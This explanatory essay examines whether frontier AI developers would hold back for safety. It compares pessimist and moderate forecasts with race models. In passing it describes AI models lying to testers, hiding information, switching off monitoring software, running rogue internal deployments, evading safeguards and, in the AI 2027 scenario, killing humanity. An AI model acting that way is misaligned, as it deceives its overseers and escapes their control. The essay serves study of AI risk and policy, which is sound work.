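# Would AI companies hold back? Forecasts of racing and restraint compared with what the companies did

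## The dispute, and what counts as restraint

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The group is small, mostly because these models are expensive to build. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written by more than 100 experts for an international group of governments, put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

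The fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe goes back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing. Its present form starts from how companies make AI models. Developers train a model on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing out its behavior by hand, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The usual word for this is misalignment, which means that the system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended.

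That is harmless in a game, but in a system able to carry out long plans, hide what it was doing and resist shutdown, it could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect the problem in time. A separate worry is misuse, such as an amateur following a model's instructions to make a biological weapon.

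People who run the companies have voiced the same fear. In May 2023 several of them signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that the head of Anthropic also signed.

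Leaders of the companies building the technology say it could be lethal, and for most of the period since then few laws limited how fast they could go. Much therefore depends on the companies' own choices. Bengio and colleagues explain why the incentives behind those choices are poor. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its makers and customers. Outsiders know little about what the companies have built or what went wrong in testing. And a developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to one that does not.

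Two groups of writers made different predictions about this situation. The pessimists, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think building advanced AI on the present course will probably end in catastrophe, and they expected companies to put competition ahead of caution. The moderates, among them Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Holden Karnofsky, think the risk may well be managed. They expected companies to make real sacrifices for safety, at least after a warning shot, which is a visible failure or harm, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people the danger is real.

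A "moderate" here can still be worried about AI. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces Christiano's own estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover, including a 15% chance of a takeover by systems that humans build. The two camps disagree about how likely disaster is, and part of that disagreement is about how a handful of companies behave when a competitor is close behind.

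### From training to release

A model passes through several stages before the public can use it, and its developer can hold back at any of them.

The first is pre-training. The developer runs a vast amount of text, images and other data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. The second is post-training, a cheaper round of refinement in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalizes the ones it doesn't. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this round. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains the weights and has enough computing power can run it.

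The company's own staff usually start using it next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, and shows how different such a system can be from a public product. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which the developer designed to comply with any request. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs.

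Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to appear inside the companies first, and think some may never be released. They see a commercial incentive for this because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labor these companies have. A company whose models can do that work would pull further ahead, and its lead would then help it widen the gap.

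Outsiders rarely see this stage. But in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (summarized in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

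Testing overlaps with all of this, though it tends to be heaviest just before release. Evaluators measure whether the model can do particular dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Red teams act as attackers and try to make it misbehave. The company can then release the model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which lets it add protections or withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back.

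Public attention falls mostly on a model's release date, which comes late in its development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that stopping at different stages removes different dangers. Taking a model off the market prevents strangers from misusing it through the company's service, and ending staff use also removes the risks of internal use. Training is much harder to undo, because a thief can steal the weights even if nobody is using them. Declining to sell a dangerous model after training it therefore removes only part of the danger.

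### What the companies promise

Much of the evidence about restraint concerns written promises, and four terms recur.

A safety framework is a company's published policy setting out which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. METR helped develop the idea under the name "responsible scaling policy", or RSP. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023), an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published the first one that month and still uses the name; OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025.

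A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with only an undergraduate science degree significant help with a biological weapon. If tests show a model has reached the threshold, the company must have those safeguards in place.

A pause commitment is a promise that, if the required safeguards are not ready, the company will stop training or deploying stronger models until they are. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

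A pause commitment binds a single company, unlike an agreement among rivals to pause together, which raises legal problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines both under American antitrust law and finds little antitrust risk when a company pauses without any express or implied agreement with its competitors.

Last, a system card is a developer's own report on a model's safety tests, normally published when the model is released. It is often the only account of those tests that outsiders get.

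### A ladder of restraint

Voluntary restraint means that a company gives something up for safety when no law requires it to. The definition includes a sacrifice because even a reckless company will take safety measures that involve none. The opposite of restraint is race behavior, in which a developer accepts more risk than it would if it had no rivals, because one of them might get ahead.

Some steps would require a company to give up much more than others, so it helps to rank them from least to most demanding. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has just trained a new model.

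1. Disclosing. Larkfield publishes a test result showing that the model lied to its testers in one run out of fifty. It gets a week of bad headlines, and its rivals learn something about what the model can do.
2. Adding safeguards. Larkfield installs a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. The filter uses computing power on every request, and some biologists with legitimate questions cancel their subscriptions.
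3. Delaying a release. The model is ready to sell in March, but testers find that it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Larkfield retrains it until June. A competitor launches in April and signs several of the customers Larkfield was counting on.
4. Withholding a model. The retraining doesn't work. Larkfield never sells the model and writes off the few hundred million dollars it spent.
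5. Halting training. Larkfield stops work on its next, larger model until it understands what went wrong with this one. Its chips sit partly idle, recruiters start calling its researchers, and nobody can tell investors when work will resume.

The order is only a rule of thumb. Stopping a training run for two days costs less than delaying a finished product for six months, so an account of any real case needs to include how long the restraint lasted and, where possible, how much money or how many customers the company gave up.

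Withholding needs careful interpretation, because a company may still make heavy use of a model that customers never see. Stix and colleagues argue that developers may increasingly choose to limit external release for competitive gain, keeping their best systems to themselves and saying little about them, which could look like caution from outside. If Larkfield refuses to sell its model but uses it to write the code for the next one, the company has protected the public from misuse by customers but has given up much less of its position in the race than the word "withholding" implies.

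Promises are also hard to place on the ladder. Theorists of international conflict distinguish between signals that "tie hands", which hurt the sender only if it later breaks its word, and "sunk costs", which the sender bears immediately. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies both ideas, along with two other kinds of costly signal, to a state that wants to convince a rival it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. The distinction also applies fairly well to companies. Three months of extra testing is a sunk cost, while a pause commitment is an attempt to tie hands. Publishing the commitment requires almost no sacrifice. Once a model crosses the threshold, whether the company pauses depends on how painful it would be to break or rewrite the promise.

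### Three confusions

Some events resemble voluntary restraint and are something else.

The most common thing mistaken for restraint is a delay with commercial or technical causes. Suppose Larkfield's model slips from March to June because a shipment of chips arrived late, and the press office talks about taking the time to get safety right. Outsiders would see the same delay if testers had found a real danger. Better evidence of restraint would be a worrying test result from before the decision to delay, or a change to the model or its safeguards during the wait. The company usually holds that information and has reasons to present it favorably. Motives are also often mixed. If a launch was going to slip by a month anyway, the company may add another month for tests, and only the added month is restraint.

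Actions required by law can also be mistaken for restraint, so the date of an action can decide how to count it. When Anthropic published its framework in 2023, no law required it to. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California's governor signed on September 29, 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. Kwon and Casper describe further duties in SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December: quarterly summaries of internal use, and reports of safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Complying with these laws where they apply is welcome, but it is little evidence of how a company would behave without them.

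The rules leave developers some discretion. Under the European regime, a developer must reassess a high-risk model when its capabilities change materially, and the developer decides what "materially" means. A company shows restraint if it counts smaller changes as material and pays for the extra testing. A company that gives in to public pressure also shows restraint, because customers and newspapers cannot impose a legal duty.

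A simple model helps clarify the remaining confusion, which concerns steps that sacrifice little because no rival is close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "pacing the frontier". It describes two firms that each choose a speed $s_i(t)$ at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, $K_i(t)=\int_0^t s_i(u)\,du$, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

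If Larkfield is six months ahead of a rival working at full speed, it can stop completely for three months and still be three months ahead when it restarts. It loses some revenue but doesn't risk losing its lead, so the pause reveals very little about how Larkfield behaves under competition. If its lead were two weeks, the same pause would leave it two and a half months behind.

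## The forecast that competition would override caution

Companies that fear AI could cause a catastrophe may still race to build it if each expects a rival to build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small mathematical model of this mechanism, which underlies the pessimists' forecast. Several later models extend or correct this one.

### A race between two teams

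Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

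A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at $e=1$ it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that a disaster affects all the firms equally. The model therefore already allows for Rohin Shah's objection that a disaster would hurt the winner too.

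Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. One of them is Larkfield, which leads by $D$ and has chosen safety $s$. Its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-D$. If the rival does that, it wins, and its expected payoff is about $s-D$. If it accepts second place, Larkfield's AI turns out safe with probability $s$, and the rival's expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

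$$s(1-e)\ \ge\ s-D, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad s\le \frac{D}{e}.$$

So Larkfield can choose a safety level as high as $D/e$, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. If it is any more careful, the rival wins by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose the lead is 0.3. With $e=1$, the highest safety level Larkfield can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With $e=0.4$, that level rises to 0.75, and the chance of disaster drops to 25%. The rival then expects $0.75\times0.6=0.45$ from staying behind and $0.75-0.3=0.45$ from overtaking, so it gains nothing by lowering its own safety to get ahead. If Larkfield chose 0.9 instead, the rival would expect 0.54 from staying behind and 0.60 from overtaking. In general, as in the paper, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, capped at 1.

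The leader wins in this equilibrium but still takes risks it would rather avoid. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach it gradually, each repeatedly cutting its precautions a little because the others have, until no team would gain from another cut.

### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

To get an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. They compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for $\mu=2$ and $e=1$.

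| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors raise the risk in all three rows, because the runner-up in a larger field tends to be closer to the leader, and the leader's safety depends on that gap. But if each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

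Lower enmity ($e$) makes disaster much less likely. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, cutting $e$ from 1 to 0.4 reduces the chance from 42% to 19%.

Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's position, and when enmity is high, the danger is greatest if every team can see every other team's position. A team that discovers a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Without that information, it has to weigh the small average benefit of doing so.

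All the teams would do better if they could agree to be careful. With two teams, full knowledge and $e=1$, each team's expected payoff is about 0.29. If both could commit to total safety, each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a leader that becomes more careful on its own loses the race to a team that takes fewer precautions.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the result about knowledge depends on two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the team with the better score always wins, however small its advantage. They replaced this with a probability of winning that rises with a team's advantage, at a rate set by a "decisiveness" parameter $m$. The 2013 model is the special case in which $m$ is infinite. At $m=6$, a team whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 86% of the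 time.

That change can reverse the finding. In one of their simulations, open knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ was above about 6. In less decisive races, openness helped because teams that could see they were far apart competed less hard. Total ignorance was still at least as safe as either. More decisive races were generally more dangerous, and Emery and colleagues suggest that AI races may be more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods.

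The other assumption is that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues also counted the losers' safety, and for plausible values the risk rose as they gave it more weight. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and each team has less reason to be careful when the result depends partly on the others. This matters for real companies because a developer in fourth place can still release a dangerous model.

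Some experimental evidence suggests that teams behind in the race take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Volunteers in a game have no board, customers or lawyers, so the result is at most weak evidence of how a company would act.

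The 2013 model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once. Real developers watch one another and adjust, though with a delay. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a deployment lag. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In that model, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out.

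In Gan's own model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. They race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

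These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether companies will race, and is more useful for explaining why they would. At racing speed, an extra month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A lab's impatience and the fact that it bears only part of the danger it creates would together explain turning down a reduction of at most 0.0075. Nearly all the rest of the pressure to race must come from the prize for arriving first.

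Under Gan's assumptions, when a single lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If the labs keep racing, requiring each one to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, which leaves most of the danger in place.

Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may do less research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Complete and immediate sharing of discoveries would end the race, because no lab could get ahead. This is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, because learning that a rival is close gives a lab reason to hurry only if it can still get ahead.

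### What the pessimists predicted

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The fourth is that people can't simply decide not to build it, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would delay the danger but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

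In the fifth item, Yudkowsky argued that building only weak, safe systems would not solve the problem, because a careful company's modest system does nothing to stop a careless company from building a stronger one. In his example, the careless company was Facebook's AI laboratory, which would build the stronger system six months later. He described the laboratory's leadership as openly disdainful of worries about AI safety.

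According to both items, slowing down wouldn't be enough, because somebody less careful would arrive soon afterward. Neither contains a forecast that companies will refuse to slow down.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that seeing some of the danger from AI probably wouldn't make people much more cautious, and used COVID-19 as an example. Soares had urged colleagues to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI and to push governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. By October 2022 they had, in Soares's view, achieved approximately nothing. Soares thought this ban should have been easier to win than restraint on AI, because only a handful of scientists who found the research worthwhile had an interest in continuing it. Enormous commercial interests favor pressing ahead with AI, and the argument that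 AI is dangerous is more abstract.

Some readers of Soares's post disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the best-known AI forecast of 2025, pointed out that governments can be bad at one thing and good at a harder one. COVID was only one example, and he suggested that perhaps a 10% hope of sane government behavior was still reasonable. Another reader said governments had handled nuclear non-proliferation, a harder problem, fairly well. But Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had summarized the world's successful bans by saying that it is easy to ban things as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had turned out not to be very effective in modern war, and industry had good substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. If that is right, past bans give little reason for optimism about AI, because many people want it.

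Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, thought a warning shot might even make things worse. It could come six weeks before the end rather than six years before, when it would have been useful. The strictest rules would probably appear in places that were already the most careful, and would slow cautious researchers more than reckless ones. A frightening demonstration might also persuade investors and governments that AI was powerful and that they needed more of it. Bensinger argued that frightening people would not give them an accurate understanding of the problem.

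Eli Lifland, a forecaster, offered rough estimates in a comment on Soares's post. Lifland gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would happen, a 50% chance that people working on AI risk would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.66%, and the last estimate lowers the product the most.

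Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, raised a different problem after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in early 2023. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern as writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An incident that frightens one person may look to another like a minor, easily patched bug. This objection applies to companies more directly than the comparison with COVID does. A developer has to decide whether an odd test result means something is deeply wrong, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it doesn't.

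Soares's post was about governments, and little in it concerns what a company's own leaders would do after a scare. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defender wrote that Soares placed more hope in the best corporations than in the best governments. Another commenter linked to a prediction market, which stood at 7%, on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

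The forecast most directly about companies came a year later, just after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy. Judging by AI companies' record, Campos (2023) predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that they would not adopt ambitious policies of this kind without government intervention. Campos also expected them to lobby for a weak version as the basis for law, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would be bad for innovation or for the international race.

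Campos objected most to what is now usually called a competitor clause, which lets a company change its requirements because of what rivals do. Campos called it the "white knight clause". It allows a company that considers itself responsible to keep building a dangerous system in case somebody worse builds one first. But every company considers itself responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could all say they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral, a French developer, could say they are preventing a concentration of power. Campos acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause, but thought it still undermined the commitment.

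A small extension of the race model shows how much distrust of this kind could matter. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, Larkfield can keep a safety level of up to 0.75 without being overtaken. If the rival thinks Larkfield's precautions are only half as good as they look, staying behind is worth $0.5\times s\times0.6=0.3s$ to the rival, and it will overtake unless $0.3s\ge s-0.3$. The highest safety level Larkfield can keep without being overtaken then falls to about 0.43. The rival's distrust has the same effect as raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the rival minds losing to a safe competitor no more than before. Two companies can therefore race as if they were hostile to each other when each sincerely believes it is the careful one.

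In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the pessimists' case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if any group builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task) with anything like current methods, everyone will die. A single company or country therefore can't solve the problem by withdrawing. The book calls for an international ban on the work, enforced by governments.

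Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *AI 2027* in April with Lifland and three other co-authors. It is a month-by-month story of the near future with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by 3–9 months and is also racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its research. Eventually its staff find inconclusive evidence that the latest system is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is catching up.

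In the race ending, development continues without a slowdown. The AI gains influence, builds a robot economy and then kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. The US government then pools the computing power of the leading American projects under OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers. The combined project switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read, which lets them catch misalignment. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of officials and executives.

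In the second story, humanity is saved because OpenBrain and the government together decide to give up part of the company's lead, and the government turns OpenBrain's nearest domestic competitors into collaborators. In the terms of the race model, this reduces the number of teams and widens the gap between the leader and the next one. Even the hopeful ending in *AI 2027* is therefore weak support for the idea that companies would hold back voluntarily.

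A year later, Kokotajlo and his co-authors were no more confident in the companies. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of 2028. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was "on track for this really scary status quo". Kokotajlo and colleagues again called for an agreement that covers everyone, proposing a deal between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over roughly a decade.

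### How much restraint the forecast allows

Most of these writers did not say that no AI company will ever slow down for safety, though their predictions are easy to misread that way. One well-documented delay would refute that claim.

Yudkowsky argued that even if every major developer refrained at once, this would only buy time. Bensinger, who regarded DeepMind as the leader in 2022, thought it surprising and fortunate that the company was less hostile than most to thinking about AI risk, but added that this was nowhere near sufficient. Campos believed that some companies were safer than others. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the leading project slows down.

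The forecasters mostly predicted that no slowdown would be large or widespread enough to prevent a catastrophe. A company might hold back a model for three months, or spend heavily on safeguards, without contradicting them. This makes the forecast more plausible but also harder to refute, since a determined pessimist could dismiss any delay as too short.

Some of the numbers help to prevent that. Yudkowsky's two years give a rough scale for "large enough", so a pause of a few months by one developer would be short compared with the time five others need to catch up. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to an 18-month race, so on those assumptions a real slowdown would last years. Campos's prediction is the easiest to check because it concerns what companies would write in their policies and how they would argue for them, and it doesn't depend on whether anybody dies.

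### Which steps depend on close rivals

The case for pessimism combines several arguments, and they do not all need a race.

In the race model, competition leads developers to take risks only when a rival is close. If enmity is 0.4, the model predicts that a leader who is ahead by 0.4 or more will choose total safety, because it has no competitive reason to take risks. Gan's calculations similarly suggest that a lab with no prize to lose would be willing to slow down a great deal for its own protection. Other models assume that the competitors are equal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate, and lists this among its limitations. So the forecast that competition will override caution is strongest for companies whose best models are nearly equal, and much weaker for a company with a long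 lead.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company is 3–9 months ahead of the others. Some critics argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were much closer together than that in 2025, and that they would stay close because employees who move between them take their knowledge along. If the critics are right, each company faces more competitive pressure than the scenario suggests.

Yudkowsky's argument about catching up is different because it applies even to a careful leader with a comfortable margin. Suppose Larkfield is a year ahead, takes every precaution, and builds an AI that does no harm. Another developer could still build a dangerous one later. The 2013 model excludes this possibility because its game ends as soon as one team succeeds. Yudkowsky thought a safe leader would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that no weak system could do that.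 People who expect a safe AI to protect the world from later, less safe ones will find the argument much less worrying. They disagree with Yudkowsky about what a leader could do with its lead, and evidence about the companies' caution can't settle that disagreement.

The arguments about warning shots concern whether governments and the public would respond well to evidence of danger. They don't assume a close race or a careless leader. A good response could change the result even in a close race by imposing the same limits on everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, including when one is ahead of the other. If so, an agreement between states could prevent disaster even when companies are competing closely.

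Another part of the pessimists' case does not depend on competition. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that developers must succeed on the first attempt that matters, because a failure would leave no one to try again. A single, patient company would have more time to work on the problem, but they think it would probably still fail if it went ahead with current methods. A long record of restraint would therefore be good evidence against their view of how companies behave, but it would address only part of their reason for expecting catastrophe.

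Caution does not automatically return when a rival drops out, as Emery and colleagues illustrate with the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay while physicists did more calculations. The project's team showed that this was improbable, but uncertainty about Germany's progress helped keep the work going. Citing the former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, Emery and colleagues add that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

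## The forecast that developers would hold back

Rohin Shah made the most optimistic forecast about how carefully AI developers would behave. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, the other leading moderates, expected less caution from the companies. They hoped that developers would promise to stop if tests found serious danger, and that governments would then make those promises law.

### Shah's forecast of 2019

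AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) is the transcript of an August 2019 interview with Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. He called the number extremely rough and said it felt overconfident. The estimate excluded other dangers, such as misuse.

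Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, with no sudden jump, though progress might still be fast. Weaker systems would then fail in survivable ways before stronger ones could fail in fatal ones, and developers would learn from the early failures. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he was even less confident in that estimate.

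This argument depends on what developers do after an early failure. Suppose Larkfield finds that its model has hidden information from testers. It could train the model to pass that test and put it back on sale, or it could find out why the model hid the information and correct the cause. Shah expected developers to correct the cause, and he knew that several people would disagree with him about this.

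His example was fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that the field notices problems and works on them. It is much weaker evidence that a company would delay or withdraw a valuable product, since these products stayed on the market.

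Shah also thought nearly every route to extinction would involve an AI deceiving people, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had caught a weaker system doing so first. The interviewers suggested that developers might see the deception and mistake it for an ordinary error. Shah found the idea that nobody would investigate strange, but admitted having no particular argument against the possibility.

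### The shared cost of a disaster

The interviewers then asked whether competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Shah thought this "somewhat untrue" and gave two reasons.

Shah's first reason was that extinction would harm the winner of the race as well as the losers. Even if the United States and China each believed that whoever built advanced AI first would "win the universe", both would rather lose the race than go extinct, so they would take far fewer risks. Shah did not think they would race "with no thought to safety".

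The second was that no single point decides the race. Capabilities keep improving, and a lead changes the balance of power gradually. Shah thought it unlikely that the first human-level AI would give its owner anything close to a decisive advantage.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman already includes it. In the model's terms, Shah's point is that enmity, $e$, is well below 1, because losing to a safe rival is much better than dying. Suppose $e$ is only 0.1, so that a team keeps 90% of the value of winning if a rival wins safely. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by $e$, so Larkfield can choose total safety with a lead of 0.1. With a lead of 0.02, its safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In this model, even a strong shared interest in survival leaves a high risk of disaster when two companies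 are nearly tied.

Shah's second reason is stronger because it challenges the assumption that produces this result, that even the smallest advantage wins the whole prize. If a small lead doesn't much affect the outcome, a company has little to gain by cutting precautions to get ahead. In the later version of the model by Emery, Park and Trager, less decisive races were generally safer, which supports this reasoning.

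The shared-cost argument also has limits that the model doesn't show. It works best for extinction, which would kill a company's executives along with everyone else. But if someone used a stolen AI model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims might be strangers to the company. A shared danger also restrains only people who believe in it, so if Larkfield's directors think the chance of disaster is one in a million, they may accept it for a modest commercial gain.

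Early in 2020, Shah told a reader of his newsletter that he had become less optimistic over the previous week about overcoming race dynamics. This was mainly because he had talked to people at the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI, two research groups that studied AI risk and policy. He wasn't sure how much to change his mind, and was still broadly optimistic.

### What Shah came to expect of companies

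By 2023 Shah was working on safety at DeepMind. In the interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he favored slowing AI progress worldwide if someone could enforce it. He was less sure that any single developer should slow down.

Shah was asked for the best argument against that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that some safety research works better on more capable models, and that a pause might shorten the time researchers have with the next generation of models without delaying the dangerous ones, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. He thought this was plausible but not certain. If he is right, a developer could have a safety reason for refusing to pause, but a company that just wanted to keep racing could give the same reason.

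Shah also thought competition could improve safety. AI companies badly need talented researchers, and if those researchers ask about safety before accepting a job, the companies have a reason to outdo one another on it. He called this a "race to the top on safety". Because companies might learn to look responsible without being so, Shah wanted outsiders to work out which practices matter and how to verify them.

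He did not think good intentions would be enough. He found it reasonably plausible that a company building a very dangerous system would choose the wrong safety method even though experts could have told it about a better and cheaper one. A company could make that mistake without being in a race.

Shah was more skeptical about public promises in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The interview took place on December 4, 2025, according to Wiblin, when Shah was leading work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. His biggest objection to public safety commitments was that they won't work, because a company that announces a commitment on its blog will be able to get out of it later if it wants to. He gave the example of Anthropic, which had softened the wording of its responsible scaling policy.

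Shah approved of that change, because research can show that a promised action was a mistake. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety, so that the models could help with safety research. Opinion had since moved toward removing such material, partly because a misaligned model could use it to get around safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would have been committed to a bad policy.

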